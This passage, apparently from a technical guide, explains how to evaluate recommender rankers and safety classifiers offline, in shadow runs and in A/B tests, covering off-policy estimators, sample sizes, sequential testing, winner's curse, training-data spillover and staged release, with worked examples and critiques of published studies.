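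One remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. In the first example, a cap of 2 would reduce B's contribution from 100 weighted clicks to 40 and the estimate to 9%. Each click on B would affect the estimate less, but the estimate would be much too low. The team would wrongly conclude that the new ranker is worse than the old one, which got 11%. For outcomes such as clicks, clipping lowers estimates, especially for rankers that differ most from the old one.

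Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of showings. Suppose the old ranker happened to show B 120 times instead of 100, with click rates unchanged. The basic estimate would rise to 16.9% simply because B came up more often. The weights would add to 1,089, and dividing by that total gives 15.5%, much closer to the true 15%.

In exchange, the estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. Self-normalisation can also hide missing data. If the log contained no showings of B, the estimate would be A's click rate of 10%, even though B makes up half of what the new ranker would show. The team can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be 0.56 in this case.

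A doubly robust estimator starts with a model that predicts the click rate for each item, then uses the log to correct the model's errors:

estimate = average of [Σ π_new(a | x) × q(x, a) + w × (r − q(x, shown item))]

The sum runs over every item the new ranker might show, q is the predicted click rate, and w is the weight from before. Suppose the model predicts 10% for A and 16% for B, so its estimate for the new ranker is 13%. B got 20 clicks instead of the predicted 16. With a weight of 5, the four extra clicks add 4 × 5 / 1,000 = 2 percentage points, raising the estimate to 15%.

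The method gets its name because its estimate is right on average, at least in large samples, if either the predictions or the logged probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be badly off. The method also requires building and checking another model, and the benefit may be small. In the example where the old ranker showed B 1% of the time, the method would reduce the standard error only from about 7.1 to 6.4 percentage points. Even a good model can't predict which individual users will click, so the few clicks on B still have a large effect on the estimate.

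Any estimator covers only the outcome the team specifies. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) used inverse propensity scoring and a version of it designed for lists to rank six recommenders of news or music. It compared the results with rankings based on held-out data, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one reverses the other.

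The two estimators scored 0.80 and 1.00 when the comparison emphasised accuracy, but −0.40 and −0.20 when it emphasised diversity. Bonin and colleagues conclude that such estimators are reliable only when the goal matches the logged behaviour. However, the test was somewhat unfair, because the researchers used the estimators to measure a form of accuracy and then judged them on diversity. A team can calculate diversity, as the paper defines it, directly from the items in a list, so it doesn't need an off-policy estimate.

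### How well offline results predict live ones

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) tested the link between offline and live results at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly assigned users to five groups, each with a different balance. The groups received about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

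The researchers had already tested each setting offline on data from after the training period. Recall was the share of clicked products that the model had put in its top 20. Order density was the share of those clicked products that people then ordered. The table shows the average change in a live result when an offline measure rose by 1%.

| Offline measure | Live result | Change | 95% interval |
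|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

These numbers are slopes rather than correlations, so they don't show how closely the five groups followed the trend. They are still useful for deciding between settings. Raising recall by 1% increases clicks by 0.9% and reduces orders per click by 0.2%, so orders rise by about 0.7%.

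The result is good evidence that offline tests can guide the tuning of an existing model. It is weaker evidence about new designs, because all five groups used the same model and differed in only one setting. The intervals are also probably too narrow, since Wilm and Normann treated every recommendation as a separate observation even though many went to the same people.

Offline tests have predicted live performance less reliably for new designs. The Disney+ ranker that did best in its live test had scored lower offline than a simpler variant. sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) summarises a larger mismatch at image-sharing site Pinterest, where engineers built new models to predict purchases and other conversions from ads. Offline, the new models' errors were 20% to 45% smaller than the existing model's, and their probabilities were better calibrated at every level. In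 live tests, advertisers' cost per conversion stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Why offline gains disappear

Pinterest's engineers traced the problem to differences between the model they had tested and the one that was running. According to sysdesign-wiki, some inputs the model had learned to rely on, including image data and counts of recent visits to advertisers' sites, were in the training logs but never reached the live model.

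The second fault was a mismatch between model versions. One part of the model turns a user's request into an embedding, another part does the same for each ad, and the system scores how well the two match. The ad embeddings came from hourly snapshots, so the system could compare a request embedding from one version of the model with an ad embedding from another.

Suppose the old version of a model represents an interest in shoes as (1, 0), and the new version represents it as (0, 1). Within either version, a request for shoes and a shoe ad match perfectly, with a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. But if the request comes from the new version and the ad from the old one, the score is 0. An offline test that uses only one version would not reveal this mismatch.

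Faults like these are common enough that a team should look for them before questioning its statistics. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash reduced the gap between an ad ranker's offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%, and they suggest checking for inconsistent and outdated inputs. Pinterest made such checks part of its launch process, and Pinterest Engineering's *Bridging the Gap* says this made later experiments more predictable.

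Even a correctly installed model may have little room to improve the final result. The Pinterest models worked in the middle of a sequence of stages, and sysdesign-wiki lists several ways other stages can cancel a gain. If the old model already passed on 98% of the ads that the final stage would have chosen from the full pool, a perfect replacement could add only the remaining 2%. Advertisers' budgets and the auction then filter the ads again. A model's average error can also fall with little effect on the final result, if the better predictions are mostly for ads that nobody would see.

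Another cause is that the log lacks responses to most items. Parajuli and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing ordinary offline tests with tests on much more complete data. The film data came from 51 MovieLens members who had said how interested they were in a large set of titles. The video data came from 1,411 Kuaishou users who had been shown nearly all of 3,327 short videos. They tested 97 recommender configurations on the films and 123 on the videos.

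On the film data, the highest τ between the two kinds of test was 0.43, which means they put about 72% of pairs of recommenders in the same order. On the video data, every τ was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the ordinary tests put most pairs in the wrong order. The recommender that did best on the complete video data scored 0.672 there on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.0 in one of the ordinary tests. A likely reason is that an ordinary test gives no credit for recommending a video that the user would have liked but never saw.

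Some researchers speed up the test by having the recommender choose from 1,000 randomly sampled items instead of the full catalogue. When Parajuli and colleagues made popular items more likely to be sampled, agreement on the film data improved slightly for lists of 10 but fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for lists of 100.

The video result is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that a company's own offline tests would be wrong as often. The ordinary video data had no usable time order, so the researchers had to split them at random. They also treated the share of a video someone watched as a rating, which may have hurt some of the algorithms. The more complete data record people's interest or viewing time, not their response to a live ranker.

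### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers have tried to use language models to predict the missing reactions. Bonin and colleagues gave a model a person's history as text, showed it two lists of 10 items and asked which list the person would prefer. They compared its answers with preferences calculated from logged behaviour, novelty and diversity. The best of 35 combinations of models and settings matched those preferences 66% of the time.

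When asked only once, a model judge might change its answer if the two lists switched places, or call too many comparisons a tie. The researchers reduced both problems by asking six times, swapping the lists in half the questions, disallowing ties, and taking a majority vote. But the most accurate model still often preferred one of two identical lists.

The judges were right less often when the two lists differed more in calculated value, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.69. This result is more worrying, because a reliable judge should find large differences easier to recognise than small ones. Bonin and colleagues, however, interpret it as a sign of reliability.

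When the researchers used a judge to rank the six recommenders, τ was 0.40 both with an emphasis on diversity and with equal weights. It was 0.00, no better than chance, with an emphasis on accuracy, the measure closest to what users had done. With only six systems, none of these values differed significantly from zero. The judge's ranking was more stable than those of the off-policy estimators. The researchers did not compare the judge with a live test, and they recommend it only for screening candidates before one.

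In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) compared simulated users with live results, using 67 past comparisons from A/B tests of marketing material at a large online shop. For each, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each modelled on a real customer who had taken part. Every simulated customer saw both the old and the new version, whereas real customers in an A/B test see only one.

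The simulation correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the click rate in 70% of cases, but always predicting a rise would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation tended to predict rises. The real effects were so small that repeating a live test would have shown the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

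The researchers sorted the changes into those to launch, those that did harm and those with unclear results. The simulation put 41% of them in the right group, little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. It also greatly exaggerated the changes' effects, because simulated customers responded to differences that real ones mostly ignored.

The researchers partly corrected the exaggeration by comparing simulated and real behaviour from before each test. In 16 of the comparisons, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. But the real effects were close to zero, so a program that always predicted no effect would also have a small error. The reduction in error therefore does not show that the predictions can identify the better version.

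*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the e-commerce company Shopify, had better results with larger changes. The researchers had AI agents browse two versions of an online shop and decide whether to put products in the cart. They based the agents' interests on records of real shoppers, leaving out the sessions from the A/B tests they wanted to predict. In 77% of cases, the agents correctly predicted whether shoppers would add more or fewer products to their carts. A simulation took less than an hour.

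The researchers chose shops with heavy traffic and large visual differences between the versions, which probably made the direction of the effect easier to predict. The study covers changes in a shop's appearance, so it isn't direct evidence about rankers, whose changes are often much harder to notice.

A moderately accurate simulation could still save time. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, five of which would help users, and a simulation judges both good and bad ideas correctly 70% of the time. It would pass about 3.5 good ideas and 4.5 bad ones. The team would then run about eight live tests instead of 20, but would miss about 1.5 good ideas. The Amazon results don't show that simulations are this accurate for small changes. Hut and Masoero warn that the missed ideas may be ones that help people the simulation represents poorly, such as infrequent customers.

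### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system sends a copy of each real request to the new model and records its output, while the old model continues to determine what users see. This can reveal missing inputs and mismatched versions because the new model runs on the live system. The team can also score the same requests offline and investigate any that get a different result.

For a ranker, the team can measure the delay, the computing power used and how much the new lists differ from the old ones. If eight of the top ten items are the same, the change is small. But the log contains no clicks on the two new items, since nobody saw them.

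For a safety classifier, the main measurements are the flag rate, the cost and the cases where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the two versions disagree on 700 of a million requests, and reviewers label all 700.

| | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| Only the new version flags | 200 | 50 | 150 |

The new version catches 30 more harmful requests and wrongly flags 330 fewer harmless ones. Reviewers can learn this without reading the other 999,300 requests, because both versions treat those the same way. They would need to read a sample of those requests to estimate how many harmful ones both versions miss.

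The flag rate in a shadow run can differ from the rate after release because users don't know about the flags. When the new classifier flags a request it would have blocked, the user continues the conversation, which may lead to more flags. After release, some users would give up at the first block, while others would rephrase and trigger the classifier again. A shadow run also can't show whether an annoyed user would complain or leave.

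Cunningham and colleagues tested the final version of their classifiers in a shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second as suspicious. The system flagged 0.05% of all requests, or fewer than one in 100 of those sent to the second stage.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate is probably somewhat lower than 0.05%. The period the 0.05% covers is also slightly unclear because, according to an appendix, the paper's refusal rates on live traffic come from the first week after each system's deployment.

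Anthropic also reports that the 0.05% is an 87% drop from the first-generation classifiers' 0.38%, but the comparison is not controlled. The 0.38%, from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, is the increase in refusals when Anthropic added classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is a single flag rate from a month of requests to a newer model.

The drop is about 32% when measured against the paper's own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantages were therefore lower cost and better resistance to attacks, rather than fewer refusals.

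Even these figures come from different deployments, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gaps. The researchers had set the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations, but on live requests the older design's refusal rate was about twice as high. To find out how much the new design reduced refusals, Anthropic would need to run both systems on the same requests and have reviewers check a sample of the flags from each.

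## Testing a new ranker on live users

An A/B test measures how people respond to the new ranker, which offline tests and shadow runs can't do. Each user is assigned a ranker at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance should come from the ranker.

### From assignment to decision

The team first chooses the unit of assignment. For rankers this is usually the user rather than the single request, because if the same person got different rankers on different visits, the effects of one would carry over into the results of the other. The team must then analyze the results by user too, rather than by individual recommendation.

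The team also chooses one main metric in advance, such as the share of users who click on a recommendation, though an improvement in it may not mean that users benefit. It also sets guardrail metrics, such as loading time, crashes and complaints, which must not get worse. A guardrail doesn't pass just because its change isn't statistically significant, since small tests rarely produce significant results. Suppose the team will accept at most a 0.5% fall in return visits. An estimated fall of 0.1% passes if the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3% to +0.1%, but not if it runs from −0.9% to +0.7%, because a fall of more than 0.5% is then still plausible.

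Teams normally plan a test to last a whole number of weeks, since people behave differently at weekends. When the test ends, the team should check the group sizes before looking at the results. If a split meant to be even produced groups of 1,000,000 and 990,000, the gap is about seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. A more likely cause is a fault, such as a version that crashes before it logs the visit, and the team should find it before trusting the comparison.

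### How many users a test needs

A common rule for the number of users in each group is:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric between users, and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. A result must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of results to be significant.

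If 10% of users click, the variance σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A 1% relative gain would raise the click rate from 10% to 10.1%, so the difference to detect, δ, is 0.001. The test needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.001² = 1.44 million users per group. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many users.

Much of the variance comes from lasting differences between people, some of whom click on nearly everything. CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data", removes the part that each person's earlier behaviour predicts:

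adjusted result = Y − θ(X − X̄)

Y is the user's result during the test, X is the same user's behaviour beforehand, and X̄ is the average of X over all users. The best θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Suppose the new ranker's group happened to watch 31 minutes a day before the test and the other group 30, and during the test they watch 33 and 31. The raw difference is 2 minutes. If θ is 0.8, the 1-minute gap from before the test accounts for 0.8 minutes of that, so the adjusted difference is 1.2 minutes.

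If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a quarter, so the test needs 1.08 million users per group instead of 1.44 million. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 520,000. The method doesn't help with new users, who have no history. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many tests have no earlier data, or only earlier data unrelated to the metric.

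CUPED can also make estimates less precise. In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report that one version of it more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of ByteDance's experiments, which is like throwing away eight-ninths of the users. That version uses a single θ for everyone, which can fail when the change affects some users differently from others. They recommend estimating θ separately in each experimental group, which in large samples is never less precise than making no adjustment.

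### Early stopping and multiple metrics

The 5% limit on false positives holds only if the team checks the result once, because each extra check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference. If a team tests a change that has no effect, checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will declare a difference about 14% of the time. With ten checks, the figure is about 19%. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the rate approaches 100% if the team can keep checking forever.

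One remedy is to plan a few looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each. With five looks, requiring a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time, instead of 1.96, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Alternatively, the team can require 4.56 standard errors at the first look and lower the threshold in steps to 2.04 at the last, so that only a very strong result stops the test early. *Let Them Peek* (2026), from Meta, describes such plans as rare on large platforms. One obstacle is that the standard thresholds assume each day's data are independent, while platform metrics are strongly correlated from day to day.

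Other methods let experimenters check the results any number of times. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that remain valid under continuous monitoring and reported their use in a commercial testing platform. Adobe's platform offers confidence intervals with the same property, which Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*. The betting test for distribution shift in an earlier section works on the same principle. Allowing unlimited checks widens the interval, so a test that runs to its planned end is less likely to detect a small gain.

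Checking many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking the results many times does. With 20 independent metrics and a useless change, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Naming one main metric in advance avoids most of this problem. If several metrics count as success, the team can divide the 5% threshold among them, giving each of 20 metrics a threshold of 0.25%. The team should not do the same for guardrail metrics without adding users, because a stricter threshold makes real damage easier to miss.

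### Inflated winners and novelty effects

Even a test with one metric, measured only once, tends to overstate the gains from changes that pass it. In the test above, with 1.44 million users per group, the standard error is about 0.36%, so only estimated gains above 0.70% count as significant. If a ranker's true gain is 0.5%, about 29% of such tests would reach significance, and their average estimate would be 0.92%, nearly twice the true gain.

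This is the winner's curse, and how much it matters depends on how the estimate is used. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two problems. The first is the gap between the chosen version's estimated and true effects, which misleads anyone who adds up the year's gains. The second is the loss from not choosing the best version, which correcting the estimates reduces only if it changes which version ranks first.

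The simplest correction is to test the winner again and use only the second estimate. A cheaper one is to shrink the estimate towards zero:

corrected effect = estimate × v / (v + s²)

Here s is the standard error, and v describes how much true effects vary, based on past tests. If s and the standard deviation of true effects are both 0.5%, every estimate shrinks by half. That is sensible for a measured gain of 1% but too severe for a rare success of 3%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets v grow with the estimate. With the same inputs, its formula shrinks 1% to 0.56% and 3% to 2.7%.

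They checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The original estimates missed the repeat results by 0.128 percentage points on average. Uniform shrinkage reduced this error to 0.112 points, and the flexible version reduced it to 0.101, 21% below the original error. The repeats also contain random error, so even a perfect method would not have matched them exactly. The averages cover all 167 experiments, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the winners.

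A real gain can also fade, since people click on a redesigned feed partly because it is new. If the gain is 3% in the first week, 2% in the second, 1.2% in the third and 1% in the fourth, the four-week average of 1.8% overstates the lasting gain. To check for this, a team can plot the effect against the time since each person first saw the change, using only people who joined the test at the start, and extend the test if the effect is still falling.

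An effect can also grow after launch. At the games platform Roblox, a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures representing each item, showed no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but analyses after both launches found a gain. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who describe the case in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, suggest that creators redesigned their pictures to suit the new format once it was live.

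### Spillover between users

A/B tests assume that one person's group has no effect on anyone else's results. This assumption fails when someone using the old ranker clicks on a post because a friend using the new one liked it. The test then understates the difference between the rankers.

Shared stock has the opposite effect. If users of the new ranker buy 10 extra tickets to a concert that would have sold out anyway, users of the old ranker get 10 fewer. The test shows a difference of 20 tickets, but releasing the new ranker to everyone would not increase sales.

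Assigning whole communities, cities or countries keeps most of these influences within one group. It also makes the test much less precise, because people in the same place behave alike. If each cluster has m people whose results have a correlation of c, the test needs about 1 + (m − 1)c times as many users. With 1,000 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is about 11, and the example test needs nearly 16 million users per group.

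A switchback test doesn't need clusters because it alternates the whole platform between the two rankers. But a person may see a product under one ranker and buy it under the other, and demand changes over time for unrelated reasons.

### When both groups train both models

In systems that learn from user behavior, spillover can happen through the training data as well as between people. In a typical A/B test, clicks from both groups go into one log, and both rankers retrain on all of it. Each ranker therefore learns from clicks on the other's recommendations, which it could not do after a full release. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

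The bias can make the better ranker score worse in the test. Suppose the old ranker always shows item A, which 10% of people click, and has never shown item B, which 12% would click. The new ranker uses a tenth of its showings to explore, with a click rate of 8% on those showings, and discovers B that way.

| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own data | 10% | 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 8% = 11.6% |
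| Shared data | 12% | 11.6% |

A full release of the new ranker would raise the click rate by 1.6 percentage points. But in the A/B test it appears 0.4 points worse than the old ranker, because the old ranker learns about B from the shared log without losing any clicks to exploration.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when such reversals happen. If one ranker is worse because it explores too little, sharing data can reverse the result, as in the example. If it is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the right winner, since the wasted showings count against it with or without sharing. A ranker that never explores, running on its own, loses clicks in proportion to the number of showings, T. When it shares data with one that does explore, its total losses stop growing. The true gap between the two then grows in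 proportion to T, but the measured gap grows only with the logarithm of T.

They also propose a check during a gradual release, in which the team gives the apparent winner more traffic and watches clicks across the whole platform. If overall performance falls, the comparison probably favored the worse ranker. In the example, a team that moved nearly everyone back to the old ranker would leave too little exploration to find items like B.

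#### Separating the data

The direct remedy is to train each ranker only on its own group's data. Brennan and colleagues compare this with assigning whole clusters of similar users to a group and with splitting the items as well as the users. Their equations simplify if the groups are equal in size and both rankers benefit equally from any given data. Let D be the advantage the new ranker would gain after release by producing better training data. An ordinary test misses all of D because both rankers learn from the same mixture of the two groups' data.

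| Design | Share of D the test misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | All | None |
| Separate training data | Half | Each ranker learns from less data |
| Clusters of similar users | The share of learning that crosses clusters | Less precise results |
| Separate data and items | Half, plus an error from the smaller catalogue | Users see only half the items |

Keeping the rankers' data separate still misses half of D because each ranker gets only half the data it would have after release. Under these assumptions, using clusters works better than separating the data if less than half of what a ranker learns about a user comes from people in other clusters.

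Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing from 1,000 items over 100 rounds and tested four recommenders in pairs. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated by nearly a factor of 10 how often users took up one recommender's suggestions. All three designs reduced the bias. At the settings the researchers highlight, splitting both users and items worked best and using clusters worked worst, though clusters did not introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

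The field evidence comes from a large recommender system that boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Consumption of recent content also rose in the countries without the boost, and it rose more where tastes overlapped more with those in the boosted countries. In the boosted countries, overlap made almost no difference. Training data leaking between countries would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation, and countries with similar tastes may have followed the same trends for other reasons.

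Keeping the rankers' training data separate is difficult in practice. If the new ranker gets 1% of users, it also gets only 1% of the training data and may lose for that reason alone. A team can make the test fairer by comparing the new ranker with an old one trained on another 1%, but then both are weaker than the real system. Li and colleagues add that a company running many tests at once would struggle to maintain separate copies of every model and every count of likes.

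#### Keeping some of the shared data

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a compromise. A second model estimates the probability that each record came from the old or the new group, and each ranker's training gives more weight to records typical of its own group. In simulations, this method had less bias and random error than the other methods Si tried.

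*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder filter on live advertising at the South Korean company Dable. The system picks an ad, bids for the space and logs a result only if it wins the auction. The filter keeps a record from the old model only if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly, bid nearly as much, or both, depending on the settings. The researchers judged each method by how closely it matched a reference model trained without any interference. In the table, lower distortion is better, and a good live result is a cost per click close to the reference's.

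| Training data | Distortion in simulation (× 1,000) | Live cost per click (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 19.58 (13.33 to 32.16) |
| All data shared | 6.61 | 9.73 (5.95 to 20.08) |
| Own data only | 0.80 | 10.74 (7.08 to 16.59) |
| Filtered by bid | 6.82 | 20.02 (12.16 to 34.61) |
| Filtered loosely by ad and bid | 2.87 | 24.94 (10.78 to 131.49) |
| Filtered strictly by ad | 0.51 | Not tested |

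The live test is only weak evidence for the filters. They had the best results, but the test covered one advertiser over three days, and every interval overlaps the reference's. Both filters tested live had also done worse in the simulation than using separate data. Oh and colleagues conclude that the best filter depends on the setting, which may be true, but random variation could also explain why the live results differ from the simulation's. In all 10 simulation runs, though, keeping the 22% of the other model's records where both models chose the same ad worked better than discarding all of that model's records.

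Even with perfectly separated training data, a small test would not be equivalent to a full release. Zheng and Zhao point out that creators have little reason to adapt to a ranker that few people use, and that a multiplayer game may need many players at once before it becomes popular. At Roblox, changes to the ranking objective produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. The paper doesn't report the sizes of these gains, and other factors could have affected the comparison after launch. Still, this bias lowers measured gains, while the winner's curse raises them, so a team can't assume that every measured gain is too high.

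### Long holdouts and early predictors

Some effects, such as people getting bored and leaving, take months to appear. To measure them, a team can release the new ranker to nearly everyone but keep a holdout, perhaps 1% of users, on the old version for six months. Those users go without the improvement, and engineers have to keep the old version running.

The old version is also hard to define when rankers keep learning. If the old ranker keeps retraining on everyone's data, it learns from the new ranker's recommendations, but if the team freezes it, its weights become outdated and the new ranker looks better than it is.

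Waiting six months for every decision is impractical, so teams look for short-term measures that predict the long-term result. Suppose past holdouts show that each 1% increase in the number of days people return during the first two weeks leads to 0.5% more use after six months. A new ranker that raises that number by 0.4% should then raise use after six months by 0.2%.

The prediction works only if the change affects later use through the early measure and in the same way as past changes did. A ranker that brings people back with alarming notifications might raise early return days but still drive people away later. The 0.5 should also come from past experiments rather than ordinary usage data. People who return often in their first two weeks are more loyal anyway, so a simple correlation would exaggerate the effect of raising early return days.

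### Rating the items that a change moved

*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters designed to remove stale items before ranking at Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos with hundreds of millions of daily users. One filter uses a language model to judge whether a newer article has made an older one out of date. The other predicts how quickly an item will collect its lifetime traffic and removes the item once it should have received 90% of that traffic.

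Users can report an item as stale, but so few do that no single A/B test could show a significant change in reports. The researchers therefore paid for ratings. Each week for four weeks, they sampled items that had got more views in the test group than in the control group (promoted items) and items that had got fewer (demoted items), with larger differences making an item more likely to be chosen. Five people rated each item, and it counted as stale if at least three said it was. The researchers then subtracted the share of demoted items that were stale from the share of promoted items that were stale.

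| Filter | Promoted items stale | Demoted items stale | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple age and engagement rules | 4.00% | 4.10% | −0.10 ± 1.22 |
| Newer article replaces older | 1.68% | 5.87% | −4.19 ± 2.25 |
| Predicted lifetime traffic | 7.90% | 11.00% | −3.10 ± 2.56 |
| Both new filters | 4.33% | 11.24% | −6.91 ± 2.23 |

The researchers tuned every version to leave engagement unchanged, so the simple rules could not win by removing large amounts of content.

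Sampling only the items that the filters moved greatly reduces the number of ratings needed. If the filters moved 2% of all views and 5% of views were stale, a difference of 6.91 points among the moved views would change the overall stale share by only about 0.14 points. By the sample-size rule, detecting that change with random samples from each group would take about 400,000 rated items per group, while detecting a 6.91-point difference between promoted and demoted items takes about 240 of each. However, this difference alone doesn't show how much stale content remains in the feed.

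To measure the effect on users, Bai and colleagues ran a two-month joint holdback, turning off both filters for a group of people. Compared with that group, people with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items (± 0.07), saw a feed that was 0.13% more diverse (± 0.04) and had 0.26% more positive engagement (± 0.18). The comparison was randomised, and the effects were small but statistically significant.

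User reports of stale items fell much more, by 54.9% over two years. This before-and-after comparison is evidence that the filters helped, but the holdback is better evidence of cause because Google also upgraded the models and extended the filters to more places during those two years.

### Interleaving and offline estimators

If the goal is only to learn which of two rankers people prefer, researchers can use interleaving, which takes far fewer users. Interleaving merges both rankers' results into one list, as Joachims and colleagues did to compare their two search rankers. In a common version, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first, and the two then take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining item. Each click counts for the ranker that added the clicked item.

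Interleaving shows each person a mixture of both rankers' choices, so differences between heavy and light users cancel out. Joachims and colleagues needed only 257 queries for a statistically significant result. But interleaving shows which ranker people prefer, not how large the gain is. It also can't show whether a ranker brings people back next month, since everyone sees results from both, and it doesn't suit a service that recommends one item at a time.

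A newer proposal keeps the ordinary A/B test and changes the calculation. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, borrow from off-policy estimation and give each result the weight:

weight = (π_new − π_old) / (π_new + π_old)

Here π is each ranker's probability of showing the item the user saw. If both rankers were equally likely to show it, the weight is zero because the result can't help distinguish them. The estimated gain is the sum of the two groups' average weighted results.

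The earlier example, in which the old ranker shows item A 90% of the time and the new one 50%, shows how this works. With 1,000 showings in each group, the expected clicks are:

| | Old group's clicks | New group's clicks | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 90 | 50 | −0.4 / 1.4 = −0.29 | −40 |
| Item B | 20 | 100 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 | 80 |

The total is 40, and 40 / 1,000 = 4 percentage points, which matches the true gain from 11% to 15%. The ordinary comparison also averages 4 points, but its standard error is 1.5 points instead of 0.8, so it would need more than three times as many users for the same precision.

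Konishi and colleagues simulated A/B tests with the same Kuaishou viewing data that Parajuli and colleagues used. The ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400 observations to pick the wrong ranker no more than 5% of the time, while the new one needed 100 to 200. The test was favourable in some ways because the researchers built artificial rankers that chose videos with known probabilities and never learned during the test.

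The improvement is not guaranteed either. If people watched every video for exactly one minute, the ordinary averages would have no random error, but the weighted totals would still vary with the items that happened to appear. A doubly robust estimator should reduce this problem by subtracting a prediction of each result before weighting. Like other off-policy estimates, the weighted estimate also ignores effects on later visits, which an ordinary comparison of users would pick up. It looks most useful for immediate outcomes such as clicks, and it still needs a live trial.

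### Staged release

Teams usually combine these tests with a gradual release, so that a serious fault reaches few people. A plan might look like this:

| Share on the new ranker | Length | What the team looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Two days | Crashes, delays and large falls in use |
| 10% | One week | Damage to guardrail metrics |
| 50% | Two weeks or more | The main metric |
| 99% | Several months | Lasting effects, compared with a 1% holdout |

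In the early stages, a team can detect only large problems. With 100,000 people on the new ranker and millions on the old one, it has an 80% chance of noticing a 2.7% relative fall in a 10% click rate, but it would probably miss a 1% fall. The even split gives the most precise comparison for a given number of users. Zheng and Zhao also recommend it for checking whether the effect grows as more people get the new ranker.

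The team should compare the two groups within each stage instead of pooling the stages. If the share of users on the new ranker rises from 1% to 50% on a Saturday, most of the new ranker's data come from the weekend, and pooling would mix the ranker's effect with the weekend's.

The team will check results throughout the release, so it should use a monitoring method that allows repeated looks. It should also write its rollback rules before the release, so that disappointing results can't influence them. Each rule specifies a metric, a limit and an action. For example, the system might automatically restore the old ranker if the entire confidence interval for the change in crashes is above 1%, or if the one for return visits is entirely below −0.5%. An unnecessary rollback usually delays the release by a few days, while a harmful ranker affects more people at each stage of the release, so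 the team can require less evidence to roll back than to release.

Rules like these detect only damage to the metrics they cover, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had already reached its users. A ranker that learns is also harder to withdraw than ordinary software. Restoring the old weights takes minutes, but the log contains days of responses to the new ranker's choices, and the old ranker will learn from them at its next retraining. The team can exclude those records from retraining if every record is labeled with the model version that produced it.

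## Measuring a safety change when harm is rare

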